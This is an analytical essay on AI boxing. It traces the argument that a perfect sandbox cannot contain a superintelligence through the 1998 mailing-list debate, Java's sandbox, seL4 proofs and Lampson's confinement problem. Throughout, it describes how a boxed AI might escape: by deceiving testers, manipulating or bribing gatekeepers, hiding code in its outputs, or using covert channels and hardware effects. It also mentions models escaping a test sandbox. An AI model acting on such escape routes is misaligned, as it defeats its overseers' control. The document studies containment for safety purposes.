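# The argument that a perfectly secure sandbox would not contain a superintelligent AI

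## The claim, its premises and its origin

Boxing an AI means isolating it so that it can affect the world only through channels its keepers have chosen. Since the late 1990s, critics have argued that boxing would fail against a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, even if the software confining it had no flaws. Somebody has to read what the AI writes, and a clever enough AI could deceive or persuade its readers, or use the organisations and machines around them, and so have large effects outside the box while the software worked exactly as intended.

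A sandbox is software that runs a program while limiting what it can do to the machine and the network. Web browsers contain one because they routinely run code written by strangers. A box for an AI would include a sandbox and probably many other safeguards, such as a locked room, a computer with no network connection, and rules about who may talk to the AI and what they may do with its answers. The sandbox's surroundings are the people, organisations, machines and networks outside it. An output channel is any intended route by which information leaves the box, including a line of text on a screen.

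Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, but the idea has spread from hobbyists' mailing lists to writing on national security. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks" and states that AI researchers now anticipate it.

A developer might confine a superintelligent AI for two reasons. The first is to find out how it behaves in a place where it can do no damage. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) starts from the expectation that prudent teams will test artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people in all areas) heavily before using it. Developers already test weaker systems this way. Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, discusses models that escaped from a sandbox without internet access, where OpenAI had kept them for internal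 tests. The second reason is to get some use from an AI before anyone has grounds to trust it. The usual proposal is an oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions.

### The messages of 9 December 1998

The argument took shape in a single day on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped that technology would vastly extend human life and ability. That week they were discussing what values to give a superintelligence. In the morning, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) proposed in *RE: Singularity: AI Morality* choosing them by creating many different AIs, watching how they treat each other in contained environments, repeatedly selecting those that behave morally, and releasing them once their behaviour looks stable. He worried that evolutionary pressure would resume in the outside world, so the good behaviour would last only if that world rewarded it.

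Billy Brown (1998), a programmer, answered about an hour later that even a mildly "Transhuman" AI, one somewhat beyond human ability, would work out what was going on and fool its testers about its morality. He added that a full superintelligence would get round any security, "either through coding or social engineering". Social engineering means getting past security by deceiving or persuading people. Brown's first objection is more fundamental than the second, because Hanson's plan ends with the testers releasing the AI themselves, so an AI that fooled them would not have to break any security.

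Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998), who later made a career of AI safety, replied more bluntly that any AI people can safely contain is not the sort they need to worry about. He also said that breeding superintelligences in a sandbox would guarantee that at least one went mad and broke out. The first claim is close to circular, since it makes "impossible to contain" part of the definition of a worrying AI. It also leaves open where, between a mail filter and a superintelligence, containment stops working.

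Brian Atkins then asked whether the list had ever discussed secure containment properly. Many members seemed to believe that an AI would break out whatever anyone did, and he found this "a little far-fetched". Yudkowsky raised four issues in his reply, *Re: Singularity: AI Morality (AI containment)* (1998).

The first issue Yudkowsky raised was software flaws, because even the best programs are not absolutely secure. His second was manipulation. He wrote that human minds have evolved defences against familiar attacks by other humans, and that this specialisation leaves them open to other kinds of attack. An AI that fully understood how persuasion works in the brain could control people, and it would need only one person to create an opening that it could widen by other means. His third issue was physics. Researchers had already defeated hardened chips by physically interfering with them,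 so a superintelligence might be able to disturb the hardware even if the software were flawless.

The fourth issue was that isolation would slow the AI down. Java, his example of a secure programming language, ran about ten times slower than C++. A sandbox fit to hold a superintelligence would need further layers, with Java itself running on simulated hardware, and he estimated that the AI would run a thousand times slower in total. He thought that would probably be enough for "less scrupulous groups" to have an AI ten years earlier. A thousand is roughly ten doublings, so this estimate assumes that computers double in speed every year; if they doubled every eighteen months, the lag would be fifteen years. If security also ruled out spreading the work over a network, the AI would be thousands or millions of times slower still. Running hundreds of superintelligences in such a sandbox on one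 computer, roughly what Hanson's test required, would not be possible until around 2070.

Yudkowsky considered delay dangerous because he believed he was in a race. In a message of 7 December 1998, he had written that the main reason to build a self-improving AI was to beat the nanotechnologists, whose self-copying machines he expected to destroy the world within a few years. The figures are now out of date. Java systems translate programs into machine code as they run, and processors have built-in support for simulated hardware, so a sandbox on a modern machine slows a program by far less than a factor of a thousand. A developer can also cut a whole cluster of computers off from the internet without cutting the links between them. The worry about rivals does not depend on the figures, since any precaution that delays a careful developer gives less careful rivals an advantage.

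Ten minutes after Yudkowsky, another member, Dan Fabulich (1998), shifted the argument's focus to persuasion. He argued that a superintelligence would realise that it was in a box and that people could let it out, and would then only have to convince a few of them. He did not claim that it could hack through every defence. Later writers use the term "gatekeeper" for a person who talks with a boxed AI and has the power to release it.

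*RE: Singularity: AI Morality (AI containment)* (1998), Brown's second message of the day, gave six reasons for thinking containment infeasible. Three concern software. Nobody had managed perfect containment even for programs written by humans; a superintelligence would need faster machines running more complex programs, which would be harder to contain; and it would program better than any human hacker. Brown then wrote, "Even if you make a perfectly secure sandbox, we still aren't safe," the sentence on which the later argument rests. The other three reasons concern people and institutions. Testers have to talk to the AI to learn what it is like, and it could persuade them, bribe them, or give them valuable programs containing part of itself. It could go to court and argue that it was a person whom its owners held as a slave, which Brown believed was true. It could also win over the public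 through reporters.

Reasons five and six considerably widen the range of people the AI could target, because even a strict gatekeeper is no defence against a court order or a public that has come to see the box as a prison.

Atkins (1998) then imagined a large corporation that builds a superintelligence to beat its rivals. The corporation keeps the AI in a physically secure room, cut off from the internet and all other computers, and sets very strict procedures for the staff who deal with it. Atkins suggested that this would contain the AI, barring wild discoveries in physics. The facility removes the network risk and partly addresses the risk from staff. But to beat its competitors, the corporation has to take the AI's output out of the room and act on it. Brown (1998) made this point in reply, asking whether the owners would have the AI write programs no human can understand to run on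 computers outside the vault, design machines nobody can understand for people to build, or solve social problems by giving advice that people then follow.

### Why the example was Java

Boxing an AI requires running a program nobody has reason to trust and stopping it from doing harm. In 1998, Java was the best-known attempt to do this. Sun Microsystems had released it in 1995, and web pages soon began to carry small Java programs that a visitor's browser downloaded and ran. Because the code came from strangers, the browser ran it in a sandbox that checked it and denied it access to things like the user's files.

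Security researchers had studied Java's sandbox intensively. McGraw's *Java Security Hotlist* lists mid-1990s material that includes two books on the subject, one subtitled *Hostile Applets, Holes, and Antidotes*, and a Princeton team that specialised in the field. Yudkowsky could therefore expect his readers to remember that Sun had once had to announce a flaw in Java. He overstates things when he describes Java as a language designed for nothing but security, because Sun also wanted programs that would run unchanged on any make of computer. His lesson holds without the exaggeration, since security was a central aim of Java's designers and flaws got through anyway. Oracle's *Secure Coding Guidelines for Java SE* (2025) still warn programmers that careless code can open "the very holes" that Java's protections exist to close.

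A perfect sandbox may be possible even though real ones have repeatedly failed. The security researcher Bill Cheswick, looking back in *Java prescience?* (2012) on his early worries about the language, wrote that he still thought "a bulletproof container" could exist, and pointed to work on execution environments with formal proofs behind them. Brown's remark therefore matters more to the argument than his list of software problems. An opponent can answer reports of flaws by promising better software, and may one day deliver it, but Brown granted the better software for the sake of argument. With Yudkowsky's example added, Brown's remark becomes a thought experiment about a Java sandbox with no flaws. A year later, in *Re: purpose of AIs*, Yudkowsky (1999) imagined a similar setup, with an AI inside a Java program on an isolated machine that had only a text terminal for output.

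### The argument in five premises

None of the 1998 messages sets the argument out in order. Put together from them, it has five premises:

1. A sandbox's guarantee covers only what a program does to the machine and the network it runs on.
2. A useful AI has output.
3. The people and systems that receive the output have weaknesses that someone could exploit.
4. A superintelligence could find those weaknesses and use them.
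5. It would have reason to.

Premise 1 follows from what a sandbox is and is not specific to AI. If a spreadsheet running in a sandbox shows a wrong total, the sandbox cannot stop an accountant from acting on it.

The need for output (premise 2) is practical. An AI that sends out no information is safe in this respect but useless to its owner. Brown made this point about testing, where contact is the only way "to have any idea what the AIs are like". It applies at least as strongly to an oracle AI, which is run only for its answers.

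Everyday evidence supports premise 3, that people and institutions have weaknesses. Attackers with only human abilities routinely get past security through social engineering. Yudkowsky (2002), in *AI-Box Experiments*, later shortened the premise to "Humans are not secure." But the fact that people sometimes fall for tricks does not show that every person, under every set of rules, will eventually do any given thing.

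The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which the 1998 writers supported mainly by extrapolation. Brown said that he, only a human, had thought of his approaches in fifteen minutes, and asked what something with an IQ of a thousand would come up with. *AI safety mindset*, an essay on security thinking, defends this way of thinking. It argues that programmers who invent weak ciphers tend to imagine an attacker who sees random-looking bits and gives up, when they should imagine a determined one who keeps going. By its account, Yudkowsky asked what he would do if he were stuck on a secure server and refused to accept it. The exercise is a sound way to find holes, but it doesn't estimate how likely any of them is to work, and more intelligence helps only if there is something to find. Fabulich's prediction that the AI would "eventually" convince someone also assumes unlimited attempts.

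The list members said very little about premise 5, which concerns the AI's reasons. They took it for granted that a boxed superintelligence would want to get out. *The AGI Containment Problem* supplies part of the missing argument. An AI can have reason to influence the outside world, even if nobody gave it that aim, because doing so can help it achieve something else. For instance, more computing power or protection from being switched off would help with a great many goals. This makes the premise plausible for an AI that pursues goals in the world over time, but the premise needs a separate defence for an AI without such goals.

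### A weak conclusion and a strong one

This argument is used to support two different conclusions, and people who dispute it often dispute only one of them. The weak conclusion is that a perfect sandbox is not enough to contain a superintelligence. The first three premises show that the sandbox leaves a route open through whoever receives the output, and the last two add that a superintelligence could take that route and would have reason to. A defender of boxing can accept all of this and still work on the parts of the box other than the sandbox.

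The strong conclusion is that no box can work. Brown put it most starkly in his answer to Atkins, saying that anything that came out of the vault would be "a trap capable of freeing it, destroying us, or both". He limited this to superintelligence and allowed that a merely Transhuman AI might yield something useful. Even this limited claim goes well beyond the five premises, which establish that some output, reaching some people, would be dangerous. The claim requires every output worth having to be dangerous, however narrow the channel and whatever precautions the readers take. A design that released only answers people could check independently would be a counterexample, if anyone could build it.

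*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, a 2021 paper by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, argues on different grounds that total containment is impossible in principle. It claims that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether running it would cause harm, much as none can determine whether every program will eventually stop. This argument does not depend on gullible readers. But a result about all programs does not show that a particular AI would get out of a particular box, so it supports Brown less than the title suggests.

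In December 1998, Yudkowsky conceded that "no matter what you do" might be extreme and that there might be, say, a 5% chance of everything going right, but he concluded that no sane person would bet the planet on it. Even a fairly reliable box looks like a bad bet compared with not building the AI at all, but it looks like an obvious improvement over running the same AI without a box. *Risks and mitigation strategies*, a paper on oracle AIs by the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, makes the second comparison. Armstrong grants that people remain open to traps and social engineering, and may come to depend on the oracle, yet he finds confined AIs "still strictly safer" than unconfined ones. His argument supports boxing a given AI, whereas Yudkowsky's worry about speed concerned which AI arrives first. A developer can make its own system safer by boxing it and still lose the race to someone who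 does not box theirs.

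## What a perfectly secure Java sandbox guarantees

Premise 1 is that a sandbox's guarantee covers only what a program does to the machine and the network it runs on. Java is a good test case because its designers and critics left a long public record of how its sandbox worked and where it failed.

### How Java confined a stranger's program

Browsers started applets, the small Java programs on web pages, without asking and sometimes without the user noticing. In *Securing Java* (1999), Gary McGraw and Edward Felten give this as the reason for the sandbox. Nobody could expect people to weigh the risk of every page before opening it, so the protection had to be automatic. McGraw and Felten called Java's sandbox the most widely used of its day.

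Applets arrived as bytecode, a set of instructions for an imaginary computer. The Java virtual machine is a program that imitates this computer on a real one, either by carrying out the bytecode step by step or by translating it into the processor's own instructions. An applet could therefore reach the real machine only through the virtual machine.

The whole design relied on type safety. Every value in a Java program has a type, such as a number, a piece of text or a reference to an open file, and type safety means no program can use a value of one type as if it were another. Without that rule, a program could pass off a number as a reference to some part of the browser's memory and change the records that the security checks depended on. Operating systems usually keep programs apart by giving each its own region of memory, enforced by the processor. According to *Java Security* (Dean, Felten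 and Wallach, 1996), using types instead made Java faster and easier to build into other software, such as a browser.

Three components enforced the rules. The bytecode verifier examined an applet before it ran, because a hostile author might not have used a compiler that enforced Java's rules. It had to establish that each instruction would receive values of the right types on every possible path through the program. The virtual machine checked for errors that show up only while a program is running, such as reading past the end of a list.

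The class loader loaded the code and labelled it by origin. It also kept code from different origins separate, so an applet could not replace part of Java's own library by supplying a class with the same name.

The Security Manager applied the security policy, the list of actions a sandbox allows and forbids. To open a file, for example, an applet had to use a routine in Java's library, and that routine first called the Security Manager. The Security Manager checked which code had led to the request. If any of that code was labeled as remote, the Security Manager raised an error, which stopped the routine from opening the file.

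The three components depended on each other. The Security Manager relied on the class loader's labels and stopped applets from installing their own class loaders, and both the Security Manager and the class loader relied on the verifier to preserve type safety. McGraw and Felten compared the components to links in a chain, because a break in any one of them broke the whole sandbox. They objected to the common description of the three as layers of defence, which suggests that there is a backup if one fails.

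### From the first flaws to the removal of the Security Manager

Dean, Felten and Wallach, a team at Princeton, found a significant number of flaws in the first two browsers that ran Java. Some were coding mistakes and others came from the design of the language. They also analyzed why the flaws kept appearing. A component that makes access decisions should check every request, be impossible to tamper with, and be clear enough to verify. They found that the Security Manager, which made these decisions in Java, was weak on all three requirements. For example, library programmers had to remember to call it, and if they forgot, the request went through.

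Sun had also never written a formal security policy, so nobody could prove that an implementation followed one. It had not identified Java's trusted base, which is the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. The team concluded that Java would need significant redesign, though they guessed that rival systems would have done no better under the same scrutiny.

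Sun repaired the flaws and researchers found more. In 1999 McGraw and Felten put the Java runtime at more than 28,000 lines of code, not counting the virtual machine, and thought programs of that size extremely hard to verify. That October, Billy Brown cited Java in *RE: Preventing AI Breakout*, his reply to list members who had suggested keeping an AI inside a simulated world. "We can't even make the Java VM fully secure," he wrote, adding that a simulated world would be far more complex and so would have more holes.

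Java's later history supports his point about the engineering. The first version had only eight packages of library code, few enough for programmers to add the checks by hand. The library then grew quickly, and a redesign in Java 1.2 required all code, local or remote, to hold a specific permission for each resource it used. Developers found the permissions so hard to work out that many granted all of them. *JEP 411* (2021), OpenJDK's proposal to retire the Security Manager, also states that the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 entries on a 2020 industry list of the most dangerous kinds of software weakness. In 2018, Oracle had already dropped the browser plug-in that ran applets.

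In *JEP 486*, Mullan and Buckley (2024) then set out how Java 24 would permanently disable the Security Manager. By that time more than 1,000 methods in the library had to check permissions, and the developers had written about 4,000 tests for the feature, many of them to confirm that a past escape no longer worked. Mullan and Buckley wrote that without the Security Manager, "the concept of a sandbox will no longer exist" in Java. They advise anyone who wants to confine a Java program to do it from outside, with the operating system or a hypervisor, which runs several simulated computers on one real machine.

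People still disagree about what failed in Java's sandbox. In a 2015 discussion on the Linux news site LWN, the commenter Cyberax, in *Unsafe Blocks*, cited Java as proof that a programming language cannot isolate hostile code. Another commenter replied that the core model seemed reasonably sound and that the trouble lay in the huge library around it. The second explanation fits the record better. Type safety is still a respected way to prevent whole classes of error, but Java's designers relied on far too much code being faultless. A perfect sandbox is more plausible if only a small amount of code has to be perfect.

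### What "perfectly secure" would mean

Suppose somebody did build a flawless Java sandbox, as Brown allowed for the sake of argument. To say precisely what it would guarantee, let *A* be the set of actions that the security policy allows. The sandbox is perfectly secure if this statement is true:

*For every program p and every input x, every action that p takes inside the sandbox, when given x, belongs to A.*

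This is a strong guarantee, and critics of boxing sometimes underrate it. It covers every possible program, so the intelligence of a program's author makes no difference. If the statement holds, a superintelligence cannot write a program that opens a forbidden file, just as it cannot find two odd numbers with an odd sum. Brown's point that an AI would program better than any human hacker therefore does not weaken the guarantee.

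The impossibility result in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* does not rule out such a sandbox either, because a sandbox does not have to predict whether a program will cause harm. It only has to check each action the program attempts and block any that is not on the list of permitted actions.

A secrecy guarantee must be stated slightly differently, because no single action shows that a secret has leaked. The usual method compares two runs that differ only in the secret. If an observer who is not entitled to the secret sees exactly the same thing in both runs, nothing about the secret has reached that observer. A policy can still allow information to flow along named channels, and the proof then shows that it flows along no others.

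Security researchers use the word "secure" in several ways, and only some of them match a statement like this. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) distinguishes a system that withstands the attacks people actually make on it over some period, one that withstands all possible attacks, and one that withstands every attack by an adversary with specified powers. Proofs establish security in the third sense, but laypeople tend to understand the word in the second. Murray and van Oorschot found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned one verified system by name alongside words such as "unhackable".

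### The nearest real thing

That system is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the central part of an operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, and a microkernel is a minimal one. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives its size as 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. seL4 can confine a program much as Java's sandbox did, by giving the program access to some resources but not others.

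The main proof, finished on 29 July 2009, shows that the seL4 kernel's code does exactly what a mathematical specification describes. A computer checks every step of this proof and the ones that build on it. Further proofs show that a kernel matching the specification stops one program from reading or altering another's data, or taking its resources, without authorisation. For some processors, another proof shows that the machine code matches the source code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

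According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, in more than fifteen years of testing and use, nobody has found a defect in seL4's verified code of the kind the main proof rules out. People have found defects in every kind of code that the proofs don't cover. Java has no comparable record, so seL4 is the best evidence that the thought experiment's perfect sandbox is a realistic goal.

By Heiser's account, however, the first proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify 8,500 lines of code, and the effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. The Java runtime of 1999 was more than three times as large as that code. If its specification were larger in the same proportion, a proof would have taken roughly ten times the work, or more than 100 person-years, not counting the virtual machine.

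AI is now making formal verification easier. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers the whole run of an ordinary Linux program, down to its machine code. The project behind it combines frontier AI models with expert guidance. A developer could therefore use one AI to prove that the sandbox for another is sound. People would have to trust only the program that checked the proof, not the AI that wrote it.

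The checker then needs to be sound too. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become very effective at finding flaws in software, including the proof checker of Lean, the widely used system he created for computer-checked mathematics. Lean now comes with a checker that Anthropic's Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. That checker depends on a compiler that might contain errors, so the developers made a second version in another programming language, reasoning that the same error is very unlikely to occur in both.

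### What the proof takes for granted

A proof about software is a proof about a mathematical model of the software and the machine. It applies to the real machine only as far as the model is accurate. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* gives an unusually frank list of what has to be true for seL4:

- The hardware works as its specification describes, and nobody has tampered with it or run it outside its operating limits.
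- A few hundred lines of low-level code, about 340 on Arm processors, are correct.
- The kernel correctly manages the processor's caches, which are small, fast stores of recently used data, and the tables that the processor uses to look up memory addresses.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code load the kernel properly and leave it in the right state.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are either absent or well behaved.
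- For the secrecy proof only, the model includes every route along which information can travel.

The Foundation knows that this last assumption is false. The model leaves out time, and one program can affect how long another takes to run. This creates a covert channel, a route for information that the designers did not intend. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes a remedy in which the kernel divides the shared caches between programs, clears the rest of the processor's short-term state whenever it switches programs, and makes each switch take a fixed amount of time. According to Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, proving that this works depends entirely on a new contract about what the hardware will do.

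These assumptions matter in practice. In July, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced fixes for three security flaws. Two affected verified versions of the kernel, one in cache management and the other in switching between programs, and both areas are on the list of assumptions. One of these two flaws could crash the whole system. The third and most dangerous flaw allowed a complete takeover, but only in unverified versions. Similarly, a verified file-compression program matched its proof, but kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a memory error in the Lean runtime beneath it.

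The proofs are still very useful, because they let a security reviewer set aside thousands of lines of code and concentrate on a short list. But the list also shows that the existing theorem is far from covering a computer that could run a superintelligence. Heiser notes that the proofs apply only when seL4 runs on a single processor core, though work on several cores is under way. Today's leading AI models run on large numbers of specialised chips, which routinely move data in and out of memory by themselves. Proofcraft (2026), the company that maintains the proofs, completed the set of isolation proofs for 64-bit Arm processors only in August.

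### An electronic circuit that did not match its diagram

The assumption about hardware matters because Yudkowsky's third worry in 1998 was that a superintelligence might use physics to get past flawless software. An experiment from the same period shows how physical effects can influence a machine's behavior even when its designers left them out of its description.

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a chip whose cells can be rewired by loading new settings. He wanted a circuit that could distinguish a low tone from a high one, with a steady output of five volts for one and zero for the other. With only 100 cells and no clock, the task looked nearly impossible, because each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds and the tones repeat about a hundred thousand times more slowly.

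Thompson used a computer to search for a working circuit instead of designing one himself. The computer generated fifty random settings of 1,800 bits each, loaded them onto the real chip one by one, and scored how well each distinguished the tones. It then made the next fifty by keeping the best, recombining the more successful ones and introducing random changes. At five seconds a test, 5,000 rounds took two to three weeks. The circuit worked without visible error by about round 4,100.

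He then found that only 32 cells mattered. Some of these had no wired path to the output, so according to the chip's diagram they could not affect the result, yet the circuit got worse when he fixed their values. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects. The circuit also did not use its logic gates as logic gates. The gates are small groups of transistors that behave like clean switches only when connected according to certain rules, which the search had not followed.

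The experiment shows that a blind search can find useful physical effects that the standard description of a chip omits, but not that a sandboxed program could do the same. Thompson's search controlled the chip's wiring, while a sandboxed program can only issue instructions to a processor that somebody else has wired. The search also received a score after every attempt, which a program trying to disturb its own hardware might not get. In addition, the engineers' rules exist to keep such effects from affecting how a chip behaves.

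Ordinary software has nevertheless exposed gaps between processors and their descriptions. Murray and van Oorschot note that formal models assume a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it, but researchers found memory chips for which this was untrue. Their second example is Spectre, a weakness that other researchers disclosed in January 2018. Processors work ahead of the program, and doing so left traces that existing models did not include. In *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, part of a July 2026 discussion of flaws in Linux, Alan Coopersmith likewise wrote that proofs had not protected anyone from Spectre or a related weakness, Meltdown, because the processors did not behave as the models assumed.

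A defender of boxing can reasonably reply that engineers can specify and test hardware too. Researchers have written formal descriptions of the Arm and RISC-V instruction sets, the lists of operations those processors offer, and have checked an Arm description against real chips. They can add each new discovery to the next model, as Sison's work on timing shows. A developer boxing an AI could also choose simple, well-studied hardware, even if it is slower.

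But testing cannot show that a chip has no undiscovered behaviour, and the specifications have gaps too. Arm's manual for one generation of processors leaves the result of some instructions open so that manufacturers can build them differently. Even the lowest-level specification always rests on some assumption about the physical world that people can support with evidence but cannot prove. The remaining risk from human attackers is small enough that armed forces and carmakers accept it. Nobody knows how large the risk from a superintelligence is. Thompson's circuit is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how large that risk is.

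### A program that only prints text

We can also assume that every chip behaves exactly as specified, that no information leaks through timing, and that the Java sandbox is flawless. The sandbox contains a program that may only print text in a window on a screen. The policy forbids the program to touch files, use the network or start other programs.

Suppose the program prints the correct answer to a sum. In a second run it prints a false statement about a company's finances, and in a third it prints a request that the user copy a file to another computer. The sandbox allows all three runs because the program only prints text, and the policy lets it print any text. If the user then sells shares or copies the file, those are the user's actions, taken with permissions the user already had. Every action the program took still belongs to *A*, so the theorem remains true whatever the user does.

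Java's users noticed this gap early. In May 1995 Brian Beuning, an engineer at AT&T, asked on Sun's java-interest mailing list what Java meant by "safe" and "secure". The reply defined "safe" as protecting the "host environment" from damage, and "secure" as keeping untrusted code from taking actions in that environment. It mentioned the user only under "trust", as the person who decides how much access to give. Beuning responded in *Re: definition of security and safe?* (1995) that his question then came down to "What is 'damage'?"

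He listed eight harms and thought Java was meant to prevent only the first four: handing control of his machine to another computer, reformatting a disk, restarting the machine, and giving a Java program all the permissions of its user. The last four were showing rude pictures to unsuspecting people, playing them rude sounds, using up the machine's resources, and closing the browser against his wishes.

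Four years later, McGraw and Felten made the same distinction, rating Java's defences as strong against programs that modify the system or invade privacy, and weak against those that hog resources or antagonise the user. They considered antagonism a minor nuisance, which was reasonable for applets whose authors could do little worse than play unwanted noises. But defences that are weak against a rude picture are also weak against a persuasive lie. The harm a lie does depends on the ability of whoever composed it, which the sandbox does not limit.

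Enforcement sometimes depended on the user. When an applet attempted a forbidden action in HotJava, an early browser, the browser displayed a box where the user could approve or refuse it. Dean and colleagues expected some people to stop reading these boxes and click "Okay" every time, and a flawless sandbox would still allow whatever they approved.

The same gap exists when the recipient is a machine. Mullan and Buckley observe that most threats today involve malicious data, which the Security Manager was poorly equipped to stop. The sender may have only delivered a file through a channel that the policy allows, and the harm occurs in the program that reads it. Premise 1 therefore does not depend on whether people are gullible.

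Adding a rule that the program must not print harmful text would not close the gap. A sandbox can enforce only rules that can be stated in terms of what the program does, and whether a text is harmful depends on who reads it, what they believe and what they do next. A proof that a text is harmless would need a mathematical model of the reader, and nobody has one nearly as accurate as the model of a processor. Heiser makes a related point about seL4, whose makers can prove that its specification has particular properties, but not that it has all the properties people expect, because those expectations are informal.

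Keepers can still set stricter rules about the form of the output, such as allowing only numbers, capping the length of an answer, or permitting only "yes" and "no". A perfect sandbox would enforce any of these rules without exception, and each would limit what the AI could communicate. But a false answer can still follow the rules. If a doctor asks whether a drug is safe, the sandbox would let the program print "yes" even if the drug is dangerous.

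## Output channels: why a useful box has an opening

Premise 2 is that a useful AI has output. Even if a perfect sandbox limited an AI to one-word answers, a doctor who asked it a question would still have to receive the word. Computer scientists were working on how to confine a program while still getting results from it decades before anyone discussed boxing an AI.

### Lampson's confinement problem

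Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. For example, a firm might use an outside company's program to calculate its taxes. The firm needs the result but does not want the program to pass its accounts to that company. Lampson defined the confinement problem as preventing a program from sending information to any program except its caller, here the firm.

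Lampson sorted the leaks into three classes. Storage channels are places, such as files, where the confined program can leave data for someone else to read. Legitimate channels are routes the program is supposed to use, and covert channels are routes nobody intended to carry information at all. His example of a legitimate channel was the bill that the program's owner has to receive. The program could encode some of the customer's data in the amount. Lampson thought that restricting the form of the bill would reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Reducing it to zero would take much stronger measures.

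Lampson's simplest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program. He considered it "quite impractical", because even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can leak information. His other rules leave channels open and control what goes through them. For instance, the customer could calculate the bill from the owner's published prices, so that the program cannot influence the amount.

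Covert channels were harder to control. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. He suggested that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might settle for limiting how much these channels carry. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that closing the storage and legitimate channels would slow the system only slightly, but closing the covert ones seemed to slow it unreasonably.

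*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) applied Lampson's confinement problem to AI. Yampolskiy's later essay, *The AI containment problem*, gives a text terminal as an example of a legitimate channel. Applying confinement to AI changes the problem, because Lampson wanted to protect whoever calls the program, and his rules let the program send the caller any output. A boxed AI's callers are its keepers, so those rules leave open the channel from the AI to its keepers, which worried Brown and Fabulich in 1998.

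Lampson recognized that a program might harm its caller by not performing as advertised. He set this risk aside because he knew of no general technical solution short of certifying the program. He added that a dissatisfied customer would at least have the incorrect output as evidence when claiming compensation. This recourse is little help if the output is too hard to check or the harm is permanent.

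Covert channels may threaten an AI's keepers less than they threatened Lampson's customer. In his examples, the program's owner is outside, waiting to decode the data. A boxed AI has no such partner unless somebody or something outside is prepared to respond. But keepers who rely on a narrow output channel still have to consider covert ones, because a ten-bit limit on answers achieves little if thousands of bits leave by a route they have missed.

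### A box with no output

The philosopher David Chalmers used the phrase "leakproof singularity" for the ideal of confining a superintelligence so that nothing gets out. In *The Singularity*, a reply to commentators, he traces the idea to Lampson's problem and writes that the greatest danger of leakage comes from simulations that somebody observes. He expects most simulations to be unobserved, because researchers could leave millions running overnight and gather statistics at the end. But those statistics are also output, though much narrower than a live view.

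A useful box cannot have zero output. An AI is useful to its keepers only if what it computes affects what they later do, and this requires them to observe something that depends on the computation. The only exceptions are cases where the value lies inside the box, as it might if someone ran simulated people for the sake of the lives they lead. Premise 2 is therefore almost a matter of logic, and it holds for any AI, not only a superintelligent one.

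*Isolated AI with no chat whatsoever*, an online forum discussion, makes much the same point. The opening post asked whether a superintelligent AI could still cause harm from a computer with no screen and no connections. Several people asked why anyone would build such a thing. One suggested sealing the computer in lead at the bottom of the ocean, but added that the builders might as well not make the AI. Another agreed that this would contain the AI, and said the real difficulty was "containing a strong AI while getting anything useful out of it".

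The box with no output is useful as a thought experiment, because if an AI could get out of even this box, every weaker box would fail too. As a plan, it also has a practical problem. One contributor pointed out that large programs never work the first time, so the programmers would spend a long period testing partly working versions. They would have to look at the results, and a version two weeks from completion might already be dangerous. *The AGI Containment Problem* likewise warns that testing an AI of human-level intelligence or above may itself be unsafe.

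Another contributor proposed running the AI without output, freezing it and then examining its memory. Someone objected that the memory could contain a message for whoever looked. The replies were that the AI need not be told about the inspection, and that it would be writing its message without a clear model of human minds. The second reply works only if the box contains no information about people. This would rule out today's language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

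Inspection is a form of output, since what the inspector sees depends on what the AI did. It gives the operators more control than a chat window does, because they decide where to look and how much to take out. If a simple program scans the whole memory and turns on one of two lamps, only one bit leaves the box. Far more information gets out if a researcher spends a week reading the memory.

Inspection, however wide, can also be deceived. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* warns that a contained superintelligence would have had a chance to disguise itself as harmless before anyone looked. The survey still suggests that the ability to read an AI's beliefs and goals from outside may matter even more than containment, because "eventually we'd like to put this system to use".

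### Counting the possible messages

Keepers who accept that the box needs an opening can still choose its size. An answer of *n* bits can be any of 2ⁿ messages. If *n* is small, the keepers can list every possible message before the AI runs, read each one, and remove any they don't like. The table assumes that a reader needs one minute per message and works 2,000 hours a year.

| Length of answer | Possible messages | Time for one person to vet them all |
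|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 2 minutes |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 17 hours |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | almost 9 years |
| 30 bits | about 1.07 billion | almost 9,000 years |
| 500 words of English (about 3,000 bits) | about 10⁹⁰³ | impossible |

A hundred people could vet every possible 20-bit message in a little over four weeks. Each extra bit doubles the work, so hiring more people can't keep up for long. There are far more possible 500-word texts than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, so no one could ever vet them all.

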